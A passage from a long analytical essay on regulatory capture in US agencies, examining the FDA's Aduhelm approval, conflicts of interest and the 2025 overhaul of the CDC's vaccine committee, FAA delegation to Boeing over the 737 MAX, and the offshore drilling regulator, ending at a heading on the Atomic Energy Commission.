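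The committee was not persuaded, and a council of FDA experts also gave unfavourable feedback in April 2021. By then the agency had spent nine months considering ordinary approval. It switched to accelerated approval, the route it had used for eteplirsen, and completed that review in three weeks. On June 7, 2021, it approved Aduhelm because the drug reduced amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. The label covered all people with Alzheimer's disease, though Biogen had tested the drug only in people in the early stages of the disease.

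The FDA's own review concluded that its contacts with Biogen before the committee meeting had been appropriate, although the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects". It also found that the joint document had been a mistake, given the disagreement between FDA offices.

The inspector general later examined 24 accelerated approvals and found that three raised concerns: Aduhelm, eteplirsen and a drug meant to prevent premature birth. For Aduhelm and eteplirsen, the FDA had considered analyses that were not in the company's original plan. This is risky because someone who chooses an analysis after seeing the data can pick one that makes the drug look good. The three cases do not show how common such concerns are across the whole programme, because the inspector general had chosen 10 of the 24 drugs after interviewees expressed concern about them. The report also did not judge whether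 the FDA's decisions were right. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the inspector general found procedural anomalies but no malfeasance or systemic problem.

The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA keep better records of its meetings and define when an internal council must advise on an accelerated approval. The FDA accepted only the first recommendation. The inspector general closed both in May 2026 and marked the second as unimplemented.

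### Industry pressure or patients' demands

Many experts blame the approval on corporate capture, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. Pressure from patients is another explanation. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's disease, and *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, from KFF Health News, describes an FDA under pressure from both industry and desperate patients. As with eteplirsen, patient pressure fits Carpenter's model of a neutral regulator. It could also explain why the FDA looked for another route to approval when the first seemed likely to fail.

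They do not explain the joint document or the missing records. An agency that wanted to help patients could have published its statisticians' doubts in a separate report, then approved the drug and said openly that it did so because patients deserved a chance to try it.

Pressure from industry and pressure from patients also overlap. Kanter and Mankowitz cite surveys in which 68 to 83 percent of patient organisations received money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Industry may therefore amplify patients' demands, although families facing Alzheimer's disease would want a treatment without any company's encouragement.

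FDA officials may also have believed in the drug. Dunn suggested the first formal meeting, and the agency recommended the broad label even though leaders of Biogen's Alzheimer's team worried that seeking it could damage the company's credibility. But Biogen had applied for a broad label, and an internal document recorded that the company had "NO plan to push back".

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is strong evidence that the FDA lowered its requirements for proof and that Biogen worked closely with officials to win approval. The evidence that the company's work caused the decision is less clear. A year of joint analysis could have changed how officials read the data, but the same things could have happened if Dunn's office had been convinced from the start. The case for information capture is stronger for how the committee's evidence was prepared than for the final approval, because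 the committee rejected the drug despite the flawed document.

Biogen estimated that Aduhelm might earn $18 billion a year at its peak and initially priced it at $56,000 a year per patient. But Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, offered only limited coverage, and Biogen withdrew the drug in January 2024, according to AJMC (2025). Medicare had its own reason for caution, because Biogen expected the drug to cost the programme as much as $12 billion in a single year. The case shows that a second public body can limit the damage from a doubtful approval, but the withdrawal does not prove that Aduhelm was useless, since the drug was also a commercial failure.

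### Fewer meetings and a new kind of panel

The public could see that the FDA had overruled its advisers on Aduhelm because the committee met and voted openly. In 2025 the agency held seven advisory committee meetings on drugs, compared with an average of 12 a year between 2021 and 2024, and went against the committee's vote in three cases. Two were approvals after a negative vote and one was a refusal after a positive vote, so the three decisions did not all favour industry.

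In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to stop advisory committee meetings on individual drugs because they were redundant and took too much work. Lurie had defended the committees' votes in testimony to the FDA the year before (CSPI, 2024). By March 2026 the agency was responding to some disputes in other ways. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a private press conference at which an FDA official anonymously criticised a company's treatment for Huntington's disease. Industry did not benefit in that case, but the public did not get to hear both sides question each other. Advisory meetings on drugs resumed on April 30, 2026, after a nine-month gap, and in September the FDA began a national drive to fill vacant committee seats.

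The FDA has also held "expert panels", which its officials say are exempt from the law on advisory committees. One panel discussed hormone therapy for menopause in July 2025, and the FDA commissioner later cited it when the agency asked manufacturers to remove the most serious warnings from those drugs. According to RAPS, two scholars, Daval and Kesselheim, question whether this use of panels is lawful. Critics also complained that the panels were one-sided.

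Even a formal committee offers little protection if officials choose members who favour a particular answer. In July 2026 an FDA committee considered whether specialised pharmacies should be allowed to make four peptides, small protein-like molecules that wellness influencers promote for purposes such as weight loss and healing wounds. The FDA had restricted them three years earlier over safety concerns, but Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, supported wider access. Before the meeting, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) reported that some members promoted such products. According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, FDA staff also raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. There have also been disputes over conflicts of interest on the CDC's vaccine committee.

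Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the panel narrowly endorsed all four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked. The pharmacies stood to gain, but the result also suited the health secretary's agenda. Without evidence that the pharmacies influenced the choice of members or their votes, political interference is at least as good an explanation as capture.

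## The CDC: influence over an agency that mostly recommends

The CDC also relies on outside advisers. One of its committees, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), advises it on who should receive which vaccines, and when. ACIP cannot keep a vaccine off the market, but its advice can be worth as much to a manufacturer as a licence because several laws tie public and private spending to its votes.

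### What an ACIP vote is worth

Once the CDC adopts an ACIP recommendation, private insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient. Judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from a lawsuit over ACIP's membership, lists similar rules for veterans' health care and for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

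ACIP has its most direct power over Vaccines for Children. Congress created this programme in 1993 to give free vaccines to children who are uninsured, on Medicaid or Native American, and to some who are underinsured. The health secretary must buy the vaccines on a list that ACIP draws up. About half of American children qualify, as Smith, Hinman and Pickering report in *History and Evolution of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (2014).

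About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year. For illustration, suppose half of them qualify for the programme, 90 percent of those receive a new infant vaccine, and the government pays $200 per child. The manufacturer would then earn $324 million a year from the government alone.

A recommendation also affects who can be sued. People injured by a covered vaccine must first claim from a federal compensation fund, which shields manufacturers and doctors from most lawsuits. The fund covers a vaccine only if the CDC recommends that type for routine use in children or pregnant women and Congress has taxed it. Many states also consult ACIP's recommendations when deciding which vaccines children need to attend school.

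A manufacturer could therefore gain from persuading ACIP to accept weak evidence or to recommend a vaccine for people who hardly need it. That would be weakening capture. A company might also want ACIP to prefer its vaccine to a rival's, which would be closer to entry-barrier capture. The growth of the childhood schedule, from vaccines against six diseases in 1964 to 16 in 2014, is poor evidence of capture. The industry would have wanted that growth, but it would also have occurred under an independent committee if scientists kept inventing useful vaccines.

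### Conflicts of interest on the committee

Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, studied the financial conflicts that members reported at 99 ACIP voting meetings. The average share of members with a reported conflict fell from 42.8 percent in 2000 to 5.0 percent in 2024. The table gives averages for three periods.

| Share of ACIP members at a meeting | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
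|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported conflict | 27.8 percent | 13.1 percent | 6.2 percent |
| Research support | 17.1 percent | 12.6 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Consulting | 5.0 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Stock, royalties or ownership | 4.4 percent | 0.0 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Withdrew because of a conflict | 0.3 percent | 0.9 percent | 2.1 percent |

About 14 people voted at a typical meeting after 2015, so a rate of 6.2 percent averages less than one member per meeting. Since 2016, less than 1 percent of members have had ties that bring them personal income, such as consulting fees and stock.

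Most of the remaining conflicts involve research money, which usually goes to a member's university. Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a member whose university had grants for research on a vaccine against Shigella, a gut infection. He received none of the money but stayed out of decisions on cholera vaccines that might have involved the same company. Research grants are a weaker incentive than fees, but they can help a scientist's career. Years of working with manufacturers may also lead a researcher to see vaccines as they do.

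These figures include only what members chose to report, but they may still overstate conflicts. The government's database of ACIP disclosures includes past relationships and some ties the CDC would not count as conflicts, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows*. ACIP also tends to discuss several products at one meeting, which gives each member more chances to have a conflict.

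ACIP expects members with a current conflict to stay out of discussions and votes on the product concerned. Yet between 2000 and 2007, more than a quarter of members at an average meeting reported a conflict, and almost none withdrew. Some of those conflicts may have been past ties, which did not require withdrawal. Even so, the committee of those years looks much more open to influence than the recent one. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie did not test whether conflicts affected votes in either period.

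### Where "97 percent" came from

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, told senators at his confirmation hearing for health secretary in January 2025 that 97 percent of ACIP's members had conflicts of interest. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie note that he cited a House report from 2000 about a single vaccine, but Think Global Health traces the number to a 2009 audit of forms that advisers filed in 2007.

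The audit, by the health department's inspector general, covered financial disclosure forms from outside advisers on all the CDC's committees, not just ACIP. The CDC had approved forms with at least one omission for 97 percent of these advisers. An omission could be a missing date or a grant listed in the wrong section, so an adviser who made one may have had no conflict of interest.

The audit was still damaging to the CDC. It found that 64 percent of the advisers had potential conflicts that the agency had failed to identify or resolve, and that a few had voted on matters that the rules barred them from. It also casts some doubt on the conflict rates reported for that period, because incomplete forms can hide ties. But it gives no conflict rate for ACIP, and the paperwork it reviewed dates from 18 years before Kennedy became secretary.

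By June 2025 Kennedy was citing the number for members whose forms had omissions. That was closer to what the inspector general had measured, but he was still applying an old result, which covered all CDC committees, to the current members of one committee.

### Company gifts through the CDC Foundation

Companies can also support the CDC's work with donations. Congress authorised the CDC Foundation, an independent charity, to raise private money for the agency's projects. In 2015 the journalist Jeanne Lenzer reported in *The BMJ* that companies had given more than $26 million through the foundation to a coalition on viral hepatitis. The coalition's members included manufacturers of hepatitis C tests and treatments.

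In 2012 the CDC recommended that everyone born between 1945 and 1965 be tested once for hepatitis C. Companies that stood to sell more tests and drugs as a result donated money for work that promoted testing, which gave industry a clear way to influence the agency.

It is much less clear that the recommendation was against the public interest. Some doctors objected that no trial had shown mass testing to improve health. But in 2013 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel separate from the CDC, also recommended a test for this age group. It extended the advice to most adults in 2020, and by then new drugs could cure nearly all patients.

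The CDC might have given the same advice without the gifts, because its scientists had their own reason to look for an infection that many people did not know they had. Proving that the gifts changed the advice would take evidence from inside the agency, such as a draft that became more favourable after a donor complained. The episode therefore shows a conflict of interest and an opportunity for influence, but it falls short of capture on both outcome and cause. A more convincing objection is that donors can choose which projects to fund, so an agency that depends on gifts may, over time, do more about diseases with a profitable treatment and less about others.

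### The opioid prescribing guideline

The CDC's 2016 guideline on opioid painkillers threatened opioid makers' sales by advising doctors to try other treatments first for most chronic pain, avoid high doses, and keep prescriptions for short-term pain brief. Several pain societies and patient groups attacked the draft, and the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, accused the agency of breaking the law on advisory committees. The CDC had hoped to publish the guideline in January 2016, but it opened a formal comment period and published in March.

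Some of the opponents had taken money from opioid manufacturers. In 2017 Dora Lin and colleagues examined 158 organisations' comments on the draft. Most supported the guideline, but opposition was more common among those funded by opioid manufacturers. In a report the following year, Democratic staff of the Senate homeland security committee counted almost $9 million in payments from five manufacturers to 14 advocacy groups and professional societies between 2012 and 2017.

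This is good evidence of an attempt to influence the CDC, but it does not show that the money changed the groups' views. A company may fund a group because the group already supports wider opioid use, and many patients feared losing a drug they relied on.

The opponents won only a delay of about two months and slightly looser advice on short-term pain. The CDC had first given three days' supply as the usual limit, but the final guideline said that three days would often be enough and more than seven would rarely be necessary. The CDC kept its main recommendations, so the guideline is evidence against capture of the agency on this issue, at least in 2016.

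Some of the criticism also proved justified. Insurers, state legislators and doctors turned the suggested dose limits into rigid rules, and some patients had their doses cut abruptly. In 2019 the experts who led work on the guideline warned against this misuse, and the CDC's 2022 revision removed the specific dose limits from its main recommendations. An agency that ignored every industry-funded group would have missed this risk to patients.

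### Safety advice for a meatpacking plant

In April 2020, COVID-19 spread through a Smithfield Foods pork plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. A CDC team visited and wrote a memo on how to protect the workers. Two versions became public. The final one, dated April 22, added qualifiers such as "if feasible" to the advice and stressed that the recommendations were optional. According to the Labor Department, nearly 1,300 workers at the plant caught the virus that spring and four died.

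The change in outcome is easy to see here because the two versions were issued only a day apart and the later one made weaker recommendations to the company. The change was probably also against the public interest, because Smithfield could cite the qualifiers as a reason not to space workers out if that would slow production. The CDC had no power to order the measures, so it was accurate to call them optional, but it could have said this once without weakening individual measures.

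There is also evidence of influence by the meatpacking industry as a whole. In 2022 a House subcommittee on the pandemic published documents showing that companies had lobbied the White House and the Department of Agriculture to keep plants open and restrain local health officials. Lawyers at Tyson Foods had drafted a proposed executive order a week before President Trump signed one on the same subject.

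The two versions of the memo do not show who wanted the qualifiers. Establishing that industry caused the edits would require evidence that Smithfield or its allies asked for them and that CDC officials responded. The administration had its own reasons to avoid a meat shortage and might have pressed the CDC even if no company had called. The episode comes closer to capture that weakens regulation than the hepatitis gifts or the opioid guideline do, but political interference could explain the same edits. Capture and political interference may both have contributed, since the companies lobbied the politicians who oversaw the agency.

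### The dismissal of all 17 members

On June 9, 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* quotes his statement that a "clean sweep" was necessary "to reestablish public confidence in vaccine science". In a newspaper article the same day, he complained that the committee had never recommended against a vaccine, even one that manufacturers later withdrew over safety.

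The best evidence for his case is from the late 1990s. In 1998 ACIP recommended RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. RotaShield left the market in 1999 because it could cause a dangerous blockage of the bowel. The House report of 2000 found that four of the eight members who voted for the recommendation had financial ties to companies developing rival versions of the vaccine. Those ties were worrying, although recommending RotaShield would not obviously help a rival's sales unless it made later products easier to introduce.

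Critics answered that the committee had changed since then. Only one of the 17 dismissed members had reported a potential conflict, according to Think Global Health. She had run vaccine trials and stayed out of decisions related to her research. The claim that ACIP never opposed a vaccine is also misleading. The committee withdrew its recommendation of RotaShield in 1999, and in 2016 it advised against the nasal spray flu vaccine for that winter because the spray had worked poorly.

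Kennedy could reply that money is only part of the problem. If vaccine experts share an outlook that favours manufacturers, replacing the one member with a reported conflict would achieve little. Low rates of financial conflict cannot refute this argument from cultural capture, but it needs evidence that the outlook led the committee to wrong decisions and that companies helped produce that outlook. Without that evidence, a health secretary could use the same argument against any committee whose members agreed with one another.

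Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissals and others in September 2025 and early 2026. In his order, Murphy found that only six of the 15 members at the time appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines, even on a generous reading. The others included an emergency physician, a psychiatrist and a pediatric cardiologist. The government's lawyers argued that the members all had advanced degrees and had a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Think Global Health objected that some of the new members had been paid witnesses in lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers. Those payments are also a financial tie, and they could bias a member against a vaccine.

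The new committee soon changed the CDC's advice. In June it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it replaced the routine recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines with "shared clinical decision-making", in which patient and doctor decide case by case, with no default to vaccinate. In December it voted 8–3 to make hepatitis B vaccination of newborns an individual decision if the mother had tested negative. The three votes against suggest that Kennedy's appointees did not vote as a bloc.

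Some of the largest changes bypassed the committee. In May 2025, before the dismissals, Kennedy ordered the CDC, without consulting ACIP, to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. On January 5, 2026, the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11, on the advice of three health officials from outside the agency. President Trump had asked for a schedule closer to those of other rich countries.

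### What courts, Congress and the committee have done since

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 and later added challenges to the new committee and schedule. On March 16, 2026, Murphy ruled that they were likely to win on both. He reasoned that the CDC could not change the schedule without ACIP because Congress had written the committee into the laws on insurance and vaccine purchasing. He also found that the new membership probably broke the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a committee to be fairly balanced for its task.

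The order suspended 13 appointments, the January schedule and the new committee's three votes until the court decided the whole case. The government appealed only against the suspension of the appointments. Woodward and Zorn, two Justice Department lawyers, complained in their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". According to Techdirt, a technology blog critical of the administration, Trump also tried in June to move the childhood schedule towards Denmark's by executive order.

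The appeals court heard the case on October 6. The government argued that ACIP could not meet, because a judge might also block any new members (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Some of the three judges had doubts about Murphy's order. David Barron, the chief judge, said it did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. Andrew Pincus, a lawyer for the medical groups, called the suspension an important protection for public health. The appeals judges could therefore lift the suspension of the appointments while leaving the ruling against the January schedule in force.

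Senate Democrats opened an inquiry into the dismissals, but Congress has not resolved the dispute over the changes. The administration removed Susan Monarez as CDC director after less than a month. In September 2025 she told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she agree in advance to approve ACIP's recommendations. Kennedy denied it. If her account is accurate, he wanted to control both the committee's membership and the official responsible for checking its advice.

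ACIP has not met since the March ruling, and *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) describes decision-making as stalled. At a conference covered in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), former CDC director Rochelle Walensky said the consequences included a lack of new advice on seasonal respiratory vaccines and on an early measles dose for infants during the current outbreak. The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes the *Reporter*, is one of the groups suing the government.

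Medical societies have published their own vaccine schedules in the meantime. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this a "Band-Aid" because the societies cannot do all of ACIP's work. They also cannot add a vaccine to the Vaccines for Children list. In June 2026 a new charter narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease. The health department is accepting nominations for new ACIP members until December 31, 2026.

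### Curing capture or taking control

A health secretary who finds a captured committee has good reason to act, and elected officials are entitled to change an agency's direction. But a federal appeals court held in 2020 that, under the law on advisory committees, agencies must prevent "inappropriate influences by both the appointing authority and any special interest". Removing advisers to curb a special interest's influence can give the appointing authority inappropriate influence over the committee.

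A remedy for capture should address its specific cause. If the problem is financial conflicts of interest, the secretary could exclude members who receive personal income from manufacturers, publish disclosures promptly and ensure that members with conflicts withdraw from votes. The CDC had already put members' disclosures online in March 2025. Dismissing 16 members with no reported conflict does not address that problem, and appointing replacements without the usual screening makes new conflicts harder to find. A remedy should also leave the new advisers free to reach conclusions that the secretary dislikes.

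The January schedule is the strongest evidence of political interference. The administration bypassed ACIP even though Kennedy had by then chosen every member, so industry's supposed hold over the old committee could not justify doing so. At a court hearing, the government's lawyer argued that judges could not review even a policy encouraging people to catch measles. That position would leave little to stop a health secretary from replacing expert judgement with his own.

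Kennedy also accused potential critics of capture. His department removed medical societies from ACIP's working groups, calling them "special interest groups", and he called the American Academy of Pediatrics' own vaccine schedule "corporate-friendly". The academy accepts donations from vaccine manufacturers, so it is fair to question its independence, but the donations do not show that its schedule was wrong. Removing the societies also deprived the committee of many specialists who knew the evidence.

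Manufacturers lost recommendations that had brought them sales, so these changes are not capture by the vaccine industry. They fit political interference better, even if Kennedy sincerely believed he was ending capture. His motive matters less than whether better evidence supports the new advice, and Murphy found that the government had given no adequate reason for bypassing ACIP in January.

Accusations of bias have also helped industry gain influence. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, saying that the grants compromised their independence. Scientists with industry funding remained eligible. The policy removed many academic researchers and made more room for advisers from the industries that the agency regulates. A federal court struck it down in 2020 because the agency had not justified it.

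## Agencies that delegate inspections or promote the industry they police

The FDA relies on companies for its data, but its own employees judge whether a drug is good enough. Some safety regulators delegate part of that judgement, letting a company's own staff certify on the agency's behalf that its product meets the rules. The best-known case is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Other agencies have had a double mandate to both promote an industry and police it. The clearest examples were in offshore drilling and nuclear power. Neither arrangement proves capture, but each builds the industry's interests into the regulator's daily work.

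### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. For decades it chose individual engineers at the manufacturers to act for it, and they reported to the agency. Under the present system, Organization Designation Authorization, the company manages a unit of these people itself. At Boeing they are called authorised representatives, and they act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them and decides their promotions.

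The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down when the aircraft climbed too steeply. MCAS read the aircraft's angle from only one of two sensors. On both flights that sensor was faulty, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

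The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and wrote the fullest account of what Boeing's representatives knew, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They found four occasions when representatives did not pass on important information.

| Date | What the representatives knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
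| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic" | Four of them knew of the test at some point, and the staff found no evidence that any told the FAA |
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | One agreed to the plan, apparently without telling the FAA |
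| 2016 | Pilots might not cope if MCAS activated repeatedly or a sensor failed | One raised this inside Boeing but not with the FAA |
| 2017–2018 | An alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft Boeing was delivering | One knew and did not tell the FAA |

The 2012 test was important because federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to such a problem within four seconds. But Boeing had no legal duty to share the result, and the committee's staff acknowledged that not all four cases broke FAA rules. The representatives could act for the FAA without a clear duty to tell it everything an FAA engineer would have wanted to know.

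In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The most damaging gap in the FAA's knowledge came in March 2016, when Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds and move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

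### Was the FAA captured?

The House staff called the FAA's poor oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture". Their best evidence concerns the agency's own managers rather than Boeing's representatives. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, for example over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. They had also exempted the MAX from a requirement for a modern system that alerts crews to faults, after Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49 percent did not believe it would address safety concerns.

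In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the process dealt poorly with new technology in an old aircraft model. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not make its members independent enough.

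These findings are compatible, but they matter for the charge of capture. FAA officials could not have knowingly relaxed a standard for a redesign they didn't know about. In a January 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The MCAS case is therefore strong evidence of information capture, because Boeing controlled what the regulator knew and benefited from its ignorance. It is weaker evidence that officials had come to serve Boeing. The lightning dispute is better evidence of that, although managers may also have sound reasons to overrule experts.

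Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. A company can deceive even a regulator that employs all its own inspectors if they rely on the company to tell them what has changed. But FAA engineers in the representatives' place would not have had to worry about displeasing Boeing as their employer, and at least one of them would probably have asked about the sensor.

### The 2020 reform law and its results

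Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, keeping delegation but trying to fix the weaknesses that the MAX had exposed. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*, the law's main provisions tightened oversight of delegation, required manufacturers to adopt formal safety management systems, protected whistleblowers and ordered an independent review of Boeing's unit. The law also made companies disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, gave the FAA a say over who may serve in a company's unit, and allowed fines for supervisors who interfere with the unit's work.

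The independent reviewers reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made its representatives harder to pressure, but that managers could still retaliate against them. Congress has since extended several of the law's provisions and added yearly training for members of these units, according to FAA testimony.

Congress also relaxed one part of the law. The 2020 act barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, a deadline that two further versions of the MAX were going to miss. Boeing lobbied for an exemption, and Congress granted it on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the whole MAX fleet. It is hard to say whether the exemption harmed the public, because without it pilots would have had to switch between MAX models with different alerting systems.

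The FAA also missed a manufacturing error. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it. Since 2019 the FAA, rather than Boeing, had issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new MAX, so its own inspectors had cleared this aircraft. Taking back the last step of a delegated process does little good if the error happened earlier and left no record.

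Later that year the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) concluded in an audit that the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories was "not effective", according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). Members of Congress had requested the audit well before the accident. The FAA did not use data to choose what to audit, and it did not require its inspectors to review manufacturers' checks on the first example of a new part. The inspector general made 16 recommendations, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that some Boeing workers were allowed to inspect their own work, which the FAA acknowledged looked like an inherent conflict of interest.

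The FAA has nevertheless returned the job of issuing airworthiness certificates to Boeing. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued them in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) says that the two sets of inspections produced comparable findings. Since July 20, 2026, Boeing has issued the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA has also raised its limit on MAX production, imposed after the Alaska Airlines accident, from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

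The alternating weeks were a sensible but limited test. Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and two sets of inspectors can agree because both miss the same defect. The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time on the earlier stages of production, where the Alaska Airlines error occurred.

Two events in November 2026 suggest that the problems persist. The FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of some production checks were missing, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, 2026). The inspector general also opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026). Two recommendations from the 2021 audit were still open in mid-2026. One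 was to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft models, which Boeing had used to certify the MAX.

### Leasing the seabed and policing the rigs

The FAA also once had a double mandate, to promote air travel and to regulate its safety. Congress largely removed the duty to promote in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida. Two decades later, many of the FAA's safety staff still thought their leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals, so changing the mandate had not been enough to change the priorities they saw.

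The Minerals Management Service had a stronger version of the same conflict. From 1982 it leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules on the rigs. The leases brought in billions of dollars a year. Managers could demonstrate success more easily by selling leases than by preventing accidents, so revenue could come before safety even if no oil company corrupted the agency.

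In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general found that agency staff had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and used drugs and had sex with employees of energy firms, as Newsday recounts. The worst behaviour was in a Colorado office that sold oil and gas, not among rig inspectors, although critics often cite it as proof that safety regulation was captured. A second report, in 2010, is more relevant to safety. It found that inspectors in a Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sports events, and that one had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it.

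In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. The presidential commission that investigated blamed both management failures at BP and its contractors and years of weak regulation, but found no inspector misconduct that had caused the disaster. The offshore drilling regulator had no rule on how to carry out the pressure test that the crew misread that night. It had been considering mandatory safety management plans since 1991, but the industry had resisted them in favour of a voluntary scheme.

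The long delay over safety plans is better evidence of weakening capture than the scandals are. Industry campaigned against a rule requiring the plans, and the agency held back for almost 20 years. The Interior Department made the plans mandatory within six months of the explosion, so a lack of legal authority had not caused the delay. But the agency was also short of money and expertise, and Congress and successive presidents had wanted more drilling.

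### What the offshore split changed

After the spill, the government divided the agency's leasing, safety and revenue work among three bodies. The shipping news site gCaptain describes leasing, revenue collection and safety enforcement as roles "widely seen as conflicting". The split gave safety officials a director who was not responsible for selling leases. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the new safety bureau still relied on investigation policies from before the spill. The split also did not protect the leasing or safety bureau from a president who wanted more drilling, and in 2019 the safety bureau relaxed parts of its own rule on well control, which the industry had criticised as too costly.

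The Trump administration has reversed much of the split. In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, but kept the revenue office separate. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* cites efficiency, since the bureaus shared offices and duplicated each other's management. It also cites reviews that traced the root causes of the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly to operational failures by companies, not to the structure of the old agency.

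The second reason is incomplete. Companies caused the explosion, but a safety regulator exists to catch companies' failures, and the presidential commission faulted the regulator too. The department's argument is stronger when it says that the rules adopted since 2010 remain in force and that its inspectors carry out about 12,000 inspections a year. Whether those inspections stay as strict will depend on managers who are now also responsible for leasing.

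Opinion on the merger is divided. A trade association for offshore developers told reporters that having two overlapping agencies had led to inconsistency and delay. In *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, the environmental group NRDC predicted a return to regulatory capture. Former investigators of the old system warned of problems for safety oversight (Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*), and senior Democrats asked for a formal inquiry (Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

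In August 2026 the merged agency proposed changes to the rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, as part of what the department called "American Energy Dominance" (Oil & Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*). Later that month its acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that he was leaving for Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Halliburton is the oilfield services company that cemented BP's well before the 2010 explosion. The move shows a close tie between the agency and the industry, but Halliburton's influence isn't needed to explain the proposal, because the administration openly wants to expand drilling.

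### The Atomic Energy Commission

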